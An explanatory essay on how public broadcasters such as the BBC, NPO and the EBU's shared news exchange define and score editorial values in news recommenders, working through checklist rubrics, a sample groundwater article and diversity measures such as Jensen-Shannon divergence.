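The BBC has tried to build recommenders around its mission without drawing up a list of story criteria. Its Royal Charter defines that mission as serving all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains, and adds five public purposes. Its editorial guidelines also require fairness, accuracy and the avoidance of unjustified offence, and the law forbids libel and contempt of court. The BBC's data scientists found no established set of measures that captured all these requirements. However, the BBC recommends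 only material it has made or commissioned, so an editor has already reviewed each item. Its main worry is how software combines the items, for example by placing a distressing report where children will see it.

Editors grade the results, as they did for the Datalab team's article suggestions. They also pick out awkward stories, such as those with political, legal or upsetting content, for the developers to test on a prototype. After each round, the data scientists adjust the system or add rules to block certain items. Once the grades are good enough, the recommender must stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before the public sees it.

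This method can catch faults that nobody would find by scoring articles separately, such as two harmless stories that become offensive side by side. It also lets editors act on values they can recognise but not define. But outsiders learn only that the editors found the recommendations acceptable, not which values counted or how much. As of 2023, the BBC still judged its live recommenders by click-through rate, which its own developers considered naive. Under that arrangement, editorial values set a minimum standard and clicks measure success above it. The PSA includes the values in the score, so a story that exceeds the minimum scores higher.

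The BBC and the PSA take their values from what a broadcaster has already promised. Natali Helberger, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, starts instead from what a democracy needs from its citizens. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, applies her four models to news recommenders.

| Model | What citizens are for | What the recommender should select |
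|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Developing themselves and making their own choices | Stories that suit each reader's interests and preferred style, plus the main issues at key moments such as elections |
| Participatory | Playing an active part for the common good | The same topics for everyone, at a level that suits each reader, with society's main viewpoints in proportion |
| Deliberative | Weighing opposing ideas and looking for agreement | The topics at the centre of public debate, with different views represented equally in a calm, rational tone |
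| Critical | Noticing who lacks power and questioning elites | Marginalised voices, including emotional and provocative ones |

Suppose a parliament is debating a higher retirement age, which four in five people support. Four recommenders could draw on the same pool of stories and cover the debate differently. A liberal recommender would give plenty of coverage to readers who follow economic policy and keep showing most football fans football. A participatory one would show everyone something about the bill, perhaps a simple explainer for some and a detailed analysis for others, and most of the opinions it showed would be favourable because most people's are. A deliberative one would give opponents as much room as supporters. A critical one might lead with a roofer whose knees gave out at 58, and it would not require a polite tone.

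Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of the models better than the others, and they leave each media organisation to choose according to its mission. The PSA mixes them. Its diversity criterion is close to the critical model and its in-depth analysis criterion to the deliberative one, but its score is the same for every reader, so it doesn't allow the individual tailoring of the liberal model. Forward-looking content doesn't clearly fit any of the four models.

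A public broadcaster has obligations under several models of democracy, so it can defend drawing its criteria from more than one. But the models conflict over tone and over how much space a minority opinion deserves. If the committee has no view on which model should prevail, whoever assigns points to each criterion will settle the conflict.

### Who may decide

Journalists have no agreed list of values. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, accept that some core values recur, but they quote with approval the view that responsible use of AI in journalism depends less on lists of values than on well-organised ways to choose, contest and improve them. It therefore matters who takes part in these decisions.

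Editors are well placed to define the criteria because they know what an informative story looks like, already answer for what they publish, and can revise a faulty definition the next day. Leaving the choice to them also keeps it out of governments' control. The PSA's committee drew its editors from several countries, which should stop any one newsroom's habits from dominating. Swedish Radio also built its algorithm on values it defined in-house, its "SR values" (Zachrison, 2020, *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*).

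Yet editors don't always choose what they say they value. In a chapter of *Fast Forward*, the media researcher Matthijs Leendertse examined which AEP stories broadcasters had put on their sites. Some offered a perspective that readers would rarely find at home, such as a Lithuanian article about evacuation planning in case of war. But editors also often picked general news, such as stories about the build-up to the Olympics, where it hardly mattered which country's broadcaster had written them. Leendertse's evidence is a handful of screenshots, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that editors, like the readers in the previous section, may have different preferences when they choose stories than when they write down principles.

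Citizens have a claim to a say because they pay for the service and it exists for them. The Dutch broadcaster NPO has done the most to act on this. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes a daily survey in which thousands of people use a mobile app to rate the public value of programmes they have watched. The answers feed the public value score that NPO's recommender takes into account. NPO described a smaller panel of 1,500 to the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the method may have changed. People rate only what they have watched, so the survey misses the views of those who avoided a programme, and they may have avoided it because the programme ignores people like them.

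Meese and Herbertson propose a way round this for Australian news, which they call "civic ground truth". They plan to collect every article that the commercial site News.com.au publishes in a month and have a nationally representative panel rate a sample. Each respondent would judge how far randomly selected articles serve both personal interest and the public interest. Software would then estimate ratings for other articles from features such as how famous the people in the headline are, the emotional tone and how surprising the wording is. The survey had not yet taken place when the proposal appeared in September 2025.

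The random selection is an improvement, but the features seem weak because they mostly describe how much attention a headline is likely to attract. Dry headlines about a change in pension law and about parking permits could look similar to the software, even if the panel cared far more about the pension law. And because the method uses headlines, pictures, bylines and dates instead of full texts, a broadcaster could use it to learn which subjects people consider important but not which articles treat them well, so editors would still have to judge depth.

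Averaging the ratings can also give too little weight to small groups. If a story matters to a linguistic minority that makes up 2% of the population, 98% of its rating in a representative survey will come from everybody else. Meese and Herbertson want to use several profiles of citizens so that majority opinion does not override smaller groups, but they have yet to work out what to recommend to people who care little about news. The ratings also would not come purely from the public, since respondents first read a short description of the public interest and then rate articles on dimensions the researchers have chosen.

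Lawmakers have the strongest formal claim. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek explain that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity, and that creating public service media is one way to meet that duty. Each EU member state defines what its public broadcasters are for. Burnley, who wrote *PSM Remit Principles for the Digital Media Age* as the EBU's legal director, says that the public should be able to comment on this remit, an independent body should check performance, and safeguards should stop the government from suddenly rewriting the remit for political reasons.

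The consultation text that the Rundfunkkommission (2024), the German states' broadcasting commission, issued for a reform of public broadcasting says that broadcasters should present the widest possible range of topics and opinions in a balanced way. The reform took effect on 1 December 2025, according to Media Perspektiven's *Medienrechtliche Staatsverträge in der Fassung des Siebten Medienänderungsstaatsvertrages* (2025). It also obliges broadcasters to hold a continuous dialogue with the population about the quality and development of what they offer, according to the text published by Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. They must pass the main findings to a media council that reports on how they carry out their task. A recommender that gave each reader a narrow selection would be hard to reconcile with the duty of balance, and citizens could use the dialogue to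 object formally.

European Union law leaves the choice of criteria open. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 requires member states to protect public broadcasters' editorial independence and ensure that these broadcasters offer a plurality of information and opinions, but it contains no formula for ranking stories. The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders, giving users a right to information about how they work and, on the largest services, a way to opt out of personalisation. But these rules apply to online platforms, which spread material supplied by their users, so they mostly don't cover a broadcaster's site for its own journalism.

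Lawmakers have good reasons to stop at broad values. A ministry that could define "forward-looking" might define it as coverage of its own reforms. Few politicians would have written a rule like the one in the PSA's guide for editors, which excludes stories about politicians' proposals that lack detail.

The division of labour is harder to apply to a shared European system. Burnley insists that there is no generic definition of what public broadcasters should do, because each country's needs differ, and AEP covers 17 countries. No parliament has asked for a single set of criteria for all of them. A broadcaster that adopts the PSA therefore needs to compare the four criteria with its own legal duties and decide what else it must reward in its own country.

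## Write scoring rules for depth, cross-border relevance and forward-looking reporting

Two editors using a criterion such as "in-depth analysis" could agree that a story has depth but still score it differently, one giving it a 2 and the other a 4. To make scores comparable, a broadcaster needs a rubric, a set of written rules for awarding points. Each PSA rubric lists five features, and an article earns one point for each feature it has, so scores run from 0 to 5. Most of the points in the diversity rubric depend on which group a story is about. The other three rubrics, for depth, cross-border relevance and forward-looking reporting, can be tested together on a single article.

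### Five points for each criterion

Mel and Noir print the rubrics in the appendix to their paper. In slightly shortened form, these are the points for the three criteria:

| In-depth analysis | Cross-border relevance | Forward-looking content |
|---|---|---|
| Gives verifiable facts, for example by naming the source of a figure | Involves human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Explains how someone will act on the issue |
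| Gives the details readers need to know | Explains a social or political challenge in detail | Describes at least one constructive approach in detail |
| Includes an expert voice, either a specialist reporter or a researcher | Focuses on a local, regional or national response to a global issue | Describes an innovative response to one of eight listed challenges |
| Has at least two sources, all of them named | Focuses on the broader impact on people across Europe | Offers at least one way to improve everyday life |
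| Provides broader insights | Includes original reporting | Gives enough background to put the issue in context |

The eight challenges are climate change, biodiversity, public health, migration, inflation, social conflict, AI and disinformation. If xₖ is 1 when an article has feature k and 0 when it does not, the score on a criterion is

score = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

All points count equally and nothing can lower a score. Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways, but there are only six possible scores, so articles with different answers often get the same score. There are ten ways to score 3, for instance, so an editor who wants to know why a story scored 3 has to look at the individual points.

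### Short guides for editors, long ones for the model

Editors and language models used the same points but received different guides to them. The editors' guide to in-depth analysis is about 100 words long. The models' guide is roughly twice that because it adds explanations and examples to stand in for the professional judgment that editors already have.

Most of the additions state what counts and what doesn't. The editors' guide accepts analysis from researchers who know the subject well. The model's guide requires the article to name the researcher and give their title, field or institution, and the outlet must have done the interview itself. A specialist reporter counts as an expert only if the article carries their byline. A byline that names only a news agency, such as Reuters or the Associated Press, doesn't qualify. An editor would usually recognise lightly edited agency copy without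 such a rule.

Mel and Noir took care to make the long guides faithful extensions of the short ones, but some changes affect the meaning. The editors' guide describes forward-looking stories as "inspiring", but the model's guide omits the word. The model's guide also excludes stories "considered negative or repetitive", which the editors' guide does not mention. If an editor and a model disagree about a grim but practical report on flood defences, the cause may be their different instructions rather than their ability to judge.

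The model received separate instructions for each criterion and had to write out its reasons before giving a score, because models generally answer better that way. The score can still differ from the reasons, for example when the reasons support a 3 but the model gives a 4. A broadcaster could prevent this by having the model answer the five questions separately and using ordinary software to add up the points.

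### Scoring one article

Suppose a regional broadcaster publishes an article about falling groundwater in a farming valley. According to the environment ministry, the water table has dropped 1.8 metres in ten years. Lena Horvat, a hydrologist at the regional university, tells the reporter that climate change has made winters too dry to refill the aquifer, the layer of rock that holds the water. She explains why one wet year would not be enough. The article lists the villages whose wells may run dry and describes what that would mean for farms and households. It also covers a remedy that a farmers' cooperative will start in November, diverting winter floodwater into shallow basins where it can seep into the ground. The cooperative's chair, Peter Novak, gives the cost and says that a trial raised the water table. The byline names a staff reporter who covers general local news.

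The article earns all five points for depth. The ministry figure is verifiable, the list of villages is essential information, and the hydrologist is an expert who explains causes and consequences. It names all three of its sources, counting the ministry as a source, as in the rubric's own example.

The story scores 3 on cross-border relevance because it explains a challenge, describes a local response to climate change, and includes original reporting. It does not mention rights, democracy or the rule of law, or discuss any effects outside the valley.

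For forward-looking content I would be wrong to pretend the answer is certain, so take the strict reading.

 

On that reading the article scores 4. The cooperative's plan is a constructive approach with details, it responds to climate change, and the background is sufficient. The point for improving everyday life is doubtful. The guide's examples are employment, housing, health, education, welfare and climate change mitigation. A secure water supply isn't among them, and storing water is climate adaptation, not mitigation. A lenient rater would award the point anyway. "Innovative" is also open to interpretation, since seepage basins may be new to this valley but familiar elsewhere.

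The next table shows what happens when one feature of the article changes and everything else stays the same.

| Version of the article | Depth | Cross-border | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| The hydrologist is anonymous | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The figures have no source | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The site omits the reporter's name | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| The article blames over-pumping and leaves out climate change | 5 | 3 | 3 |
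| A new passage describes the effects of falling groundwater across Europe | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The cooperative's trial failed | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| There is no remedy | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The remedy accounts for four of the article's 12 points, three for forward-looking content and one for cross-border relevance. Without the remedy, the article would still get a point for forward-looking content because it gives background, even though nothing in it would look forward.

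A story about the same basins loses a point if it leaves out climate change, because water shortage is not one of the eight challenges. Its cross-border score may stay the same, since the list of global issues for that score ends in an ellipsis and a rater may add water shortage to it.

If a minister's vague promise to "secure the valley's water" replaced the remedy, a rater who only counted points would give 1, while one who applied the guide's exclusion would give 0. Both guides exclude political proposals that lack detail, but the points include no rule for exclusions.

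### Points that reward the wrong thing

The article loses two points because the hydrologist is anonymous, one for the expert voice and one for named sources. The loss may be fair here, because a hydrologist rarely has reason to stay anonymous. But the rule on named sources also penalises investigations that depend on confidential ones. Suppose a reporter exposes bribery in a building department using three named witnesses and one official who is too frightened to be named. That article loses the point for named sources because of the official, while a routine report that quotes two press officers by name receives it.

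This conflicts with the EBU's 2014 guidelines, which require journalists to protect their sources and their anonymity "above all", especially when exposure could harm them. Journalists must also explain any sound editorial reason for not revealing a source. A better rule would award the point to an article that names at least two sources and explains why it withholds the names of any others.

Bylines create a different problem because the criteria for expertise and original reporting overlap. If the groundwater article had no hydrologist and the broadcaster's environment correspondent supplied the analysis, the correspondent's byline would add one point for expertise and another for original reporting. With an agency byline, the article would get neither point. A broadcaster that adds the two scores therefore counts the byline twice.

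Original reporting is also unrelated to cross-border relevance. Rewarding it may be useful in an exchange, where editors gain little from ten copies of the same agency story, but then it belongs in a separate criterion or in the rules for admission. A byline is weak evidence of original reporting, since reporters can put their names on rewritten press releases.

The failed trial shows a gap in the forward-looking rubric, which has no point for evidence that a remedy works. *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), a study of narrative in climate news, uses a codebook of 22 yes-or-no questions. Separate questions cover whether a story suggests a solution, whether the problem has been solved, and whether there is hope of solving it in future. Annotators must answer "no" to the last of these if the story is about a failed attempt. Reporting on failures can be valuable, since other towns may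 avoid the same mistake, but an editor looking for workable ideas needs to know whether the attempt failed. Without a point for results, an enthusiastic report based on a company's brochure can score as well as one based on five years of measurements.

### What goes wrong when the points are added

Equal weights make a second source worth as much as a broader insight. An article with two named sources and no wider insight can score 4 for depth, and so can one that explains a whole crisis with a single historian as its source. Most editors would probably prefer the article with the historian. A broadcaster could double the weight of the insight, but it would then need to justify that choice. Changing the weights also doesn't fix points that depend on each other.

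Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, review research on rubrics for judging language model output. They point out that simply adding up scores treats every criterion as independent, although some criteria make sense only if another has been met. For example, background supports a forward-looking story that contains a plan, but it doesn't make a story without a plan forward-looking.

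*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes reducing the credit for points that depend on an unmet prerequisite. If a broadcaster decided that background should keep only a fifth of its value without a constructive approach, the groundwater article without its remedy would score 0.2 for looking forward instead of 1. Somebody still has to decide which points depend on which, and a wrong link can take away credit that a story deserves. The method also can't add a quality that the rubric omits.

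Omissions matter because naming some qualities gives judges licence to ignore the rest, according to research that Chen and colleagues report. The qualities the PSA leaves out include factual accuracy.

Checklists are also poor at separating good work from excellent work. The groundwater article already has full marks for depth, so a year-long investigation of Europe's aquifers could not score higher. *JudgmentBench*, a benchmark of legal tasks cited by Chen and colleagues, found that rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, where 1 would be a perfect match, while comparing answers in pairs gave 0.908. The gap may be smaller for news articles, but the result is still a reason not to choose the best story of the day by small differences in points.

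Comparing every pair among a day's 2,000 stories would require almost two million comparisons. A broadcaster could instead use the points to reduce the pool to 20 candidates and then compare the 190 pairs among them.

### Why use a checklist at all

Despite these faults, a checklist has advantages over asking for an overall mark. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents checklist software, argues that yes-or-no questions are easier to verify individually and less subjective than a rating on a scale. They also avoid a known weakness of pairwise comparison, in which a model's choice can depend on which text comes first. An editor who disagrees with a checklist score of 3 for depth can find the missing point and check it against the article within a minute, whereas an overall mark has no separate points to check.

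Some evidence also supports scoring from 0 to 5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and model scores agreed best on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale, though the benefit varied between tasks. Agreement was highest where raters had objective cues, which favours scoring points such as "names two sources" over "provides broader insights".

Most importantly, people can correct a checklist. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Five language models answered 21 yes-or-no questions about the reporting of statistical methods in 38 studies that experts had already assessed. The models nearly always agreed with the experts on some questions, but only about 10% of the time on the worst.

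The disagreements had recognisable causes. For example, one question required a paper to report group sizes for all the statistical models it tested. The language models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for only some of them, where the experts answered "no". The researchers split that question in two, replaced vague terms with concrete ones, and dropped four questions. On the same set of studies, agreement among the experts' assessment and the five language models rose from 0.41 to 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dropping difficult questions probably explains part of the gain.

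Like that question about group sizes, the PSA's rule on sources combines two conditions. It requires at least two sources and a name for every source, so a model could find two named people, overlook an anonymous third and award the point. Splitting the rule would make such errors easier to find. According to YEP News, editors' changes to scores already help the system improve over time. Recording which point they changed would help more with this than recording the new total.

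### From closeness to shared problems

The cross-border rubric differs from how newsrooms usually select foreign stories. The classic account is *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) by Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, who studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. One is cultural closeness, because readers find familiar societies easier to understand. Others are suddenness, bad news, and the involvement of powerful countries and prominent people. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, so a distant country with little power tends to appear in the news when something terrible happens there.

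The groundwater article does poorly by those standards. The water falls slowly, nobody in the story is famous, and an editor in Estonia may never have heard of the valley, though Estonian readers may also depend on wells. The cross-border rubric gives no points for closeness, power or disaster. Three of its five points are for the explanation of a challenge, a response to a global issue, and effects across Europe, so it largely replaces geographic closeness with shared problems. The exchange already worked partly this way. By 2023, the EBU reported 25 newsfeeds on shared topics such as climate change and the cost of living.

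The wider aim is political. A public sphere, in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's sense, is the space where citizens discuss common affairs and form opinions about them. European institutions make decisions that affect many countries, but most people follow politics through national media. In *Towards a European Public Sphere?* (2004), Ruud Koopmans and Jessica Erbe distinguish two ways national debates can become more European. Vertical links connect a country with the European level, for example when a newspaper examines a decision made in Brussels. Horizontal links connect countries with each other, as when French media follow a German debate about pensions.

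YEP News pursues both, and says it aims to strengthen "a common European public sphere" through regional solutions and stories from across borders. The PSA's guides also cover both, but the points favour horizontal links. The groundwater article gets a point directly for its local response, while a report on a new EU water rule has no point reserved for it and can score only through its wider effects or the values involved.

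A public sphere needs people in different countries to take up each other's arguments, as well as a supply of foreign stories. The score can identify an article that would make sense in Estonia, but Estonian editors still have to publish it and readers have to care about it.

The rubric also has a geographic limit, though it is Europe rather than one country. A first-hand report on famine in Sudan could earn points for human rights, detailed explanation and original reporting, but it would not earn the point for effects on people across Europe unless it also covered something like refugees or food prices. The guides define relevance more narrowly, as what matters to all citizens in Europe, so a strict rater might give the story very few points. That limit suits an exchange called A European Perspective. A national broadcaster with a duty to explain the whole world would have to change the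 rule, or its software would rank distant suffering higher when it affects Europeans.

### Learning from journalists' intuition instead

Software can also learn to recognise forward-looking reporting from examples, without written scoring criteria. The Constructive News Algorithm does this for constructive journalism, which is broader than forward-looking reporting. Its developer, the Constructive Institute in Denmark, looks for solutions, nuance and democratic conversation. *The effects of constructive reporting techniques* describes solutions journalism as one form of the constructive approach, which also values context and conversation. A fair debate between two opponents of a dam might count as constructive but score almost nothing on the PSA's forward-looking rubric.

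An early project description, Google News Initiative's *Constructive Mirror (Round 6)*, described a plan to use sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is. The version that Constructive Institute built works differently. The institute's *Constructive News Algorithm* explains that its employees and journalists on its fellowship programme, most of them Danish, read more than 3,000 articles from 28 European news organisations. They rated each article from 1 to 5 by intuition, without objective criteria. Only articles rated 4 or 5 counted as constructive.

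The developers then trained BERT, a Google language model, on 80% of the articles to reproduce these labels. When tested on the remaining 20%, it gave the same label as the human raters 88% of the time, about as often as two of the institute's fellows agreed with each other.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the institute's account leaves out how many of the articles were constructive. Suppose 120 of 600 test articles were constructive. Software that rejected every article would be right 80% of the time. A classifier that missed half of the constructive articles and wrongly accepted 12 others would be right 88% of the time. The real classifier may do much better, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone.

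A smaller academic study suggests that the choice of model may matter less than the labels. Riis, Rasmussen and Tampakis (2023), in *Identifying Features of Constructive Journalism in News Articles*, also trained software to separate constructive from other articles. BERT was 81.25% accurate, while two simpler methods reached 87.50% and 89.58%. These percentages match 39, 42 and 43 correct answers out of 48, and if the test set was that small, the best method classified only four more articles correctly than the worst.

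The Constructive Institute calls its algorithm an objective marker of news quality, but "consistent" would be more accurate, since the software reproduces the intuitions of one group of journalists who share a particular training. Reproducing intuitions is also its main advantage over a checklist, because it may detect qualities of tone and balance that editors recognise but can't put into five rules. It should also be less sensitive to some superficial features, such as whether the hydrologist's name appears in the groundwater article, because the developers replaced the names of people, places and organisations with neutral substitutes. They did this so that a scandal around one politician would not affect the rating of every article that mentions that politician.

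The disadvantage is that editors can't easily change the definition. If they decided that a constructive story must include evidence that a remedy works, the institute would need to have articles rated again and retrain the model, whereas the PSA's developers could add a line to the instructions. The institute's methods indicate which parts of a text influenced a decision, but they don't give editors a rule to dispute. The classifier is also not designed for interviews, sport or obituaries, because its training data left them out.

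YEP News uses the classifier alongside the PSA to help choose its collection of constructive news. Newsrooms can also apply it to their own output. Constructive Institute's *Constructive News Mirror* offers them weekly reports on how constructive their coverage has been, and Swedish Radio is among the users. An occasional wrong label matters less in these reports than on a front page, provided the errors don't fall mainly on one subject or one desk.

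## Define diversity for one story and for a whole selection

In news selection, "diversity" has two meanings. Story-level diversity describes one article, such as one that gives voice to a group journalists seldom cover. Selection-level diversity describes a set of articles, such as a front page that covers many groups, topics or viewpoints. The PSA's diversity criterion measures only story-level diversity. A front page of the highest-scoring articles could still be monotonous, which a broadcaster can detect only by also measuring the diversity of the page as a whole.

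### Five points for under-reported groups

The diversity rubric that Mel and Noir print works like the other three, with one point for each feature an article has:

- It focuses on an ethnic or linguistic minority.
- It focuses on a disadvantaged age group or on a disability.
- It focuses on a gender or sexual minority.
- It includes a personal view or testimony.
- It gives details of a group's vulnerability, or explains the impact on an under-reported community.

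Suppose a reporter spends a week with a Roma family whose landlord wants to evict them. The mother describes her search for another flat, and the article explains why Roma families in the town rarely get a written lease. The story earns one point for the minority, one for the testimony and one for explaining the disadvantage. However good the reporting is, the score stops at 3, because the other two points require further kinds of group. If g is the number of kinds of group in focus, and t and v are 1 when the article has testimony and an account of vulnerability, then

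score = g + t + v

A story with g = 1 can score at most 3. To score 4, a story would have to be about, for example, a deaf Roma man. To score 5, it would have to focus on all three kinds of group.

An editor who sets a diversity cut-off of 4 would therefore drop the eviction story, along with every other story about a single kind of group. The same cut-off would be reasonable for depth, since an ordinary well-sourced article can score 5. Even a 3 is unusual for diversity. In Mel and Noir's trial, 55% of the editors' diversity ratings were 0.

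One argument for rewarding overlap is that people who are both disabled and members of a minority may be especially hard to find in the news. But under the criterion's short definition, a story only has to be about under-reported communities and add new voices, and the eviction story does both. A broadcaster could set a lower cut-off for diversity than for the other criteria. It could also give one point for any under-reported group and use the remaining points to score how well the article treats that group.

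Such a change would help most with testimony. Under the guide for the language models, a quote from anyone other than the author counts. If the reporter had interviewed only the mayor about the eviction, the story could still score 3. The groundwater article from the previous section would get a point for diversity because it quotes the chair of a farmers' cooperative, though it isn't about a minority. A stricter rule would give the point only when the story quotes a member of the group.

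The choice of groups is also debatable. The models' guide lists age, gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity and disability as reasons for disadvantage, but not poverty. A report on people who sleep in a railway station could therefore get points for testimony and vulnerability, but none for the group it covers. A report on a wine festival in the Italian-speaking region of Switzerland might get that point, because the guide counts the region as a linguistic minority. Raters could also disagree about a story on unequal pay, since women are not a minority but the guide lists gender as a reason for disadvantage.

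The rubric also doesn't score competing views, which the 2012 declaration promises too. An eviction story that also gives the landlord's reasons and the council's defence scores the same 3 as one that quotes only the family. Editors who want competing views have to check for them separately, either within one article or across several.

### Average distance between stories

Suppose the top five places on a page go to stories about Roma families, each with a score of 3. An editor then keeps one and replaces the others with stories about Sami herders, deaf students, transgender athletes and care-home residents, each also with a score of 3. The page now covers five groups instead of one, but the average score is still 3, and any other summary of the story-level scores would also stay the same.

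Computer scientists usually measure the variety of a list by the average distance between its items. For a list of n items, with d(i, j) as the distance between items i and j,

average distance = sum of d(i, j) over all pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

The idea suits search engines. As Vrijenhoek and colleagues point out, someone who searches for "orange" may mean the colour, the fruit, the telecom company or the Dutch royal family, and a good list of results covers them all. For news, the distance can be set to 0 if two stories concern the same group and 1 if they don't. Five stories make ten pairs. The page with five Roma stories has an average distance of 0, and the page with five different groups has an average of 1. A page with three Roma stories, one about Sami herders and one about deaf students has three matching pairs and seven that differ, so its average is 0.7.

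The result depends on what the distance measures. If the five Roma stories are about housing, football, music, schools and an election, a measure based on topic would count them as very different. Software often measures distance by comparing the words of articles, which can give a high score to a page that mixes a recipe with a war report but includes only one view on the day's main dispute.

Maximising distance can also favour extremes. Suppose five opinion articles are placed on a line from 0 (strongly against a policy) to 1 (strongly for it). If they stand at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.5. If three stand at 0 and two at 1, it rises to 0.6, so software that maximises this average will exclude every moderate article. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) warned in a manifesto, written after a workshop of computer scientists, social scientists and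 lawyers, that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity can fragment and polarise the news supply. They hold that no single measure is a gold standard.

### Comparing a selection with a target

The alternative is to decide what mix a selection should have and then measure how far it departs from that mix. Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures in the paper that applied Helberger's models of democracy to recommenders. In the table, "pool" means all the articles the software could have chosen.

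| Measure | What it compares | How to read the number |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The topics, style and difficulty of the recommended articles with those of the reader's past reading | 0 means the same mix |
| Fragmentation | The news stories that different readers receive | 0 means complete overlap, 1 means none |
| Activation | The emotional strength of the list with that of the pool | Above 0 means the list is more emotional |
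| Representation | The share of each opinion in the list with a target share | 0 means the list matches the target |
| Alternative voices | Mentions of minority and majority people in the list, relative to their mentions in the pool | 1 means the same proportions as the pool |

Alternative voices compares how likely people from minorities and other people are to make it from the pool into the list. If the pool mentions 100 people from minorities and 900 others, while the list mentions 5 and 15, the measure is (5 ÷ 100) ÷ (15 ÷ 900) = 3, so people from minorities are three times as likely to make it into the list. The paper's explanation reverses the meaning of values above and below 1, but the formula is clear. The ratio counts a mention even if the article only describes someone or treats them with contempt. The researchers acknowledge this as a serious weakness, and the PSA's testimony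 point has a similar one.

Representation can't be calculated until editors decide what balance of views to aim for, and software can't make that decision for them. In the earlier example, parliament is debating a higher retirement age, which four in five people support. A list with eight articles in favour and two against matches a target that mirrors public opinion. It misses a target that gives both sides equal room, and it is even further from one that reverses the usual balance to favour the less common view.

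The 2020 paper measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. It becomes infinite when a list contains nothing from a category that the target includes, which can easily happen with only ten places, so the researchers had to adjust the figures. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the target, Q is the list and M is their average, then

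JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

The result is always finite because M includes everything that occurs in either P or Q. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with nothing in common.

Take a pool split equally between stories about groups A and B, and a list of ten with nine stories about A and one about B. The average of 50/50 and 90/10 is 70/30. The pool's half of the calculation is

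0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = −0.243 + 0.368 = 0.126

and the list's half is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.326 − 0.158 = 0.168

The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.15 bits. Divergence doesn't rise in proportion to a list's imbalance, so this figure can look small for such a lopsided list. Against the same pool, a 60/40 list would have a divergence of only 0.007 bits.

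RADio also accounts for rank, because readers are less likely to notice items further down. One simple method gives the first place a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. With those weights, the single story about group B makes up 34% of the weighted list if it comes first and about 3% if it comes last. The divergence from the pool is 0.02 bits in the first case and 0.23 in the second, although the ten stories are the same. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* describes a simplified version of the software for newsrooms that want to try such measures.

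A divergence shows how far a list is from its reference, but not in which direction. A list with nine stories about B and one about A would also get 0.15. A low score is not always better, either. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) states that the scores have no built-in meaning of good or bad. In *D-RDW* (2025), a study of software that steers lists towards a chosen mix, the researchers wanted large divergences because their Danish news data mentioned political parties unequally and they were trying to correct for that. Readers can therefore learn very little from a divergence score unless the report also names the target.

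The pool is a particularly doubtful benchmark for coverage of under-reported groups. If newsrooms have written almost nothing about a community, a list that matches the pool will also contain almost nothing about it, yet score a perfect 0. The alternative voices measure has the same limitation, since a ratio of 1 means only that the software has not added to the newsrooms' neglect. A broadcaster could compare its list with figures from outside the newsroom, such as the census. But it would then have to decide whether a group that makes up 2% of the population should get 2% of the stories, even though most news events don't occur in proportion to population.

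### Deciding what to count

All these measures require a person or program to label the groups or opinions in each article before software can compare their shares. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found this the hardest part. Sorting opinions into "for", "against" and "neutral" is difficult even for people, so they suggest counting political parties instead. Guessing people's ethnicity or gender from their names is unreliable, and programs that recognise only two genders misclassify transgender people. They insist that the criteria for any system that promotes some voices over others must be public and open to outside audit.

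The PSA may partly solve this problem. The language model already has to identify whether a story concerns an ethnic minority, a disability and so on in order to award points. If the system also stored the name of the group, an editor could count the groups on a page at the end of each day. The labels would apply to stories rather than individuals, so a broadcaster would not need a register of who belongs to which minority. The total score alone can't be used for this count, because five different stories and five similar ones can all score 3.

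Some recent work counts frames instead of groups. A frame is the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises, and it suggests to readers how to interpret the facts. One article about new migrants may treat them as workers, another as a problem for border security, and a third as people with legal rights. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, trained a recommender to take account of 15 frames, including economics, morality, and crime and punishment. It ranks each article by

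score = similarity to the reader's past articles + λ × similarity to their past frames

where an editor can set λ anywhere from −1 to 1. A positive λ is meant to give readers more of the frames they already know, and a negative one to give them different frames.

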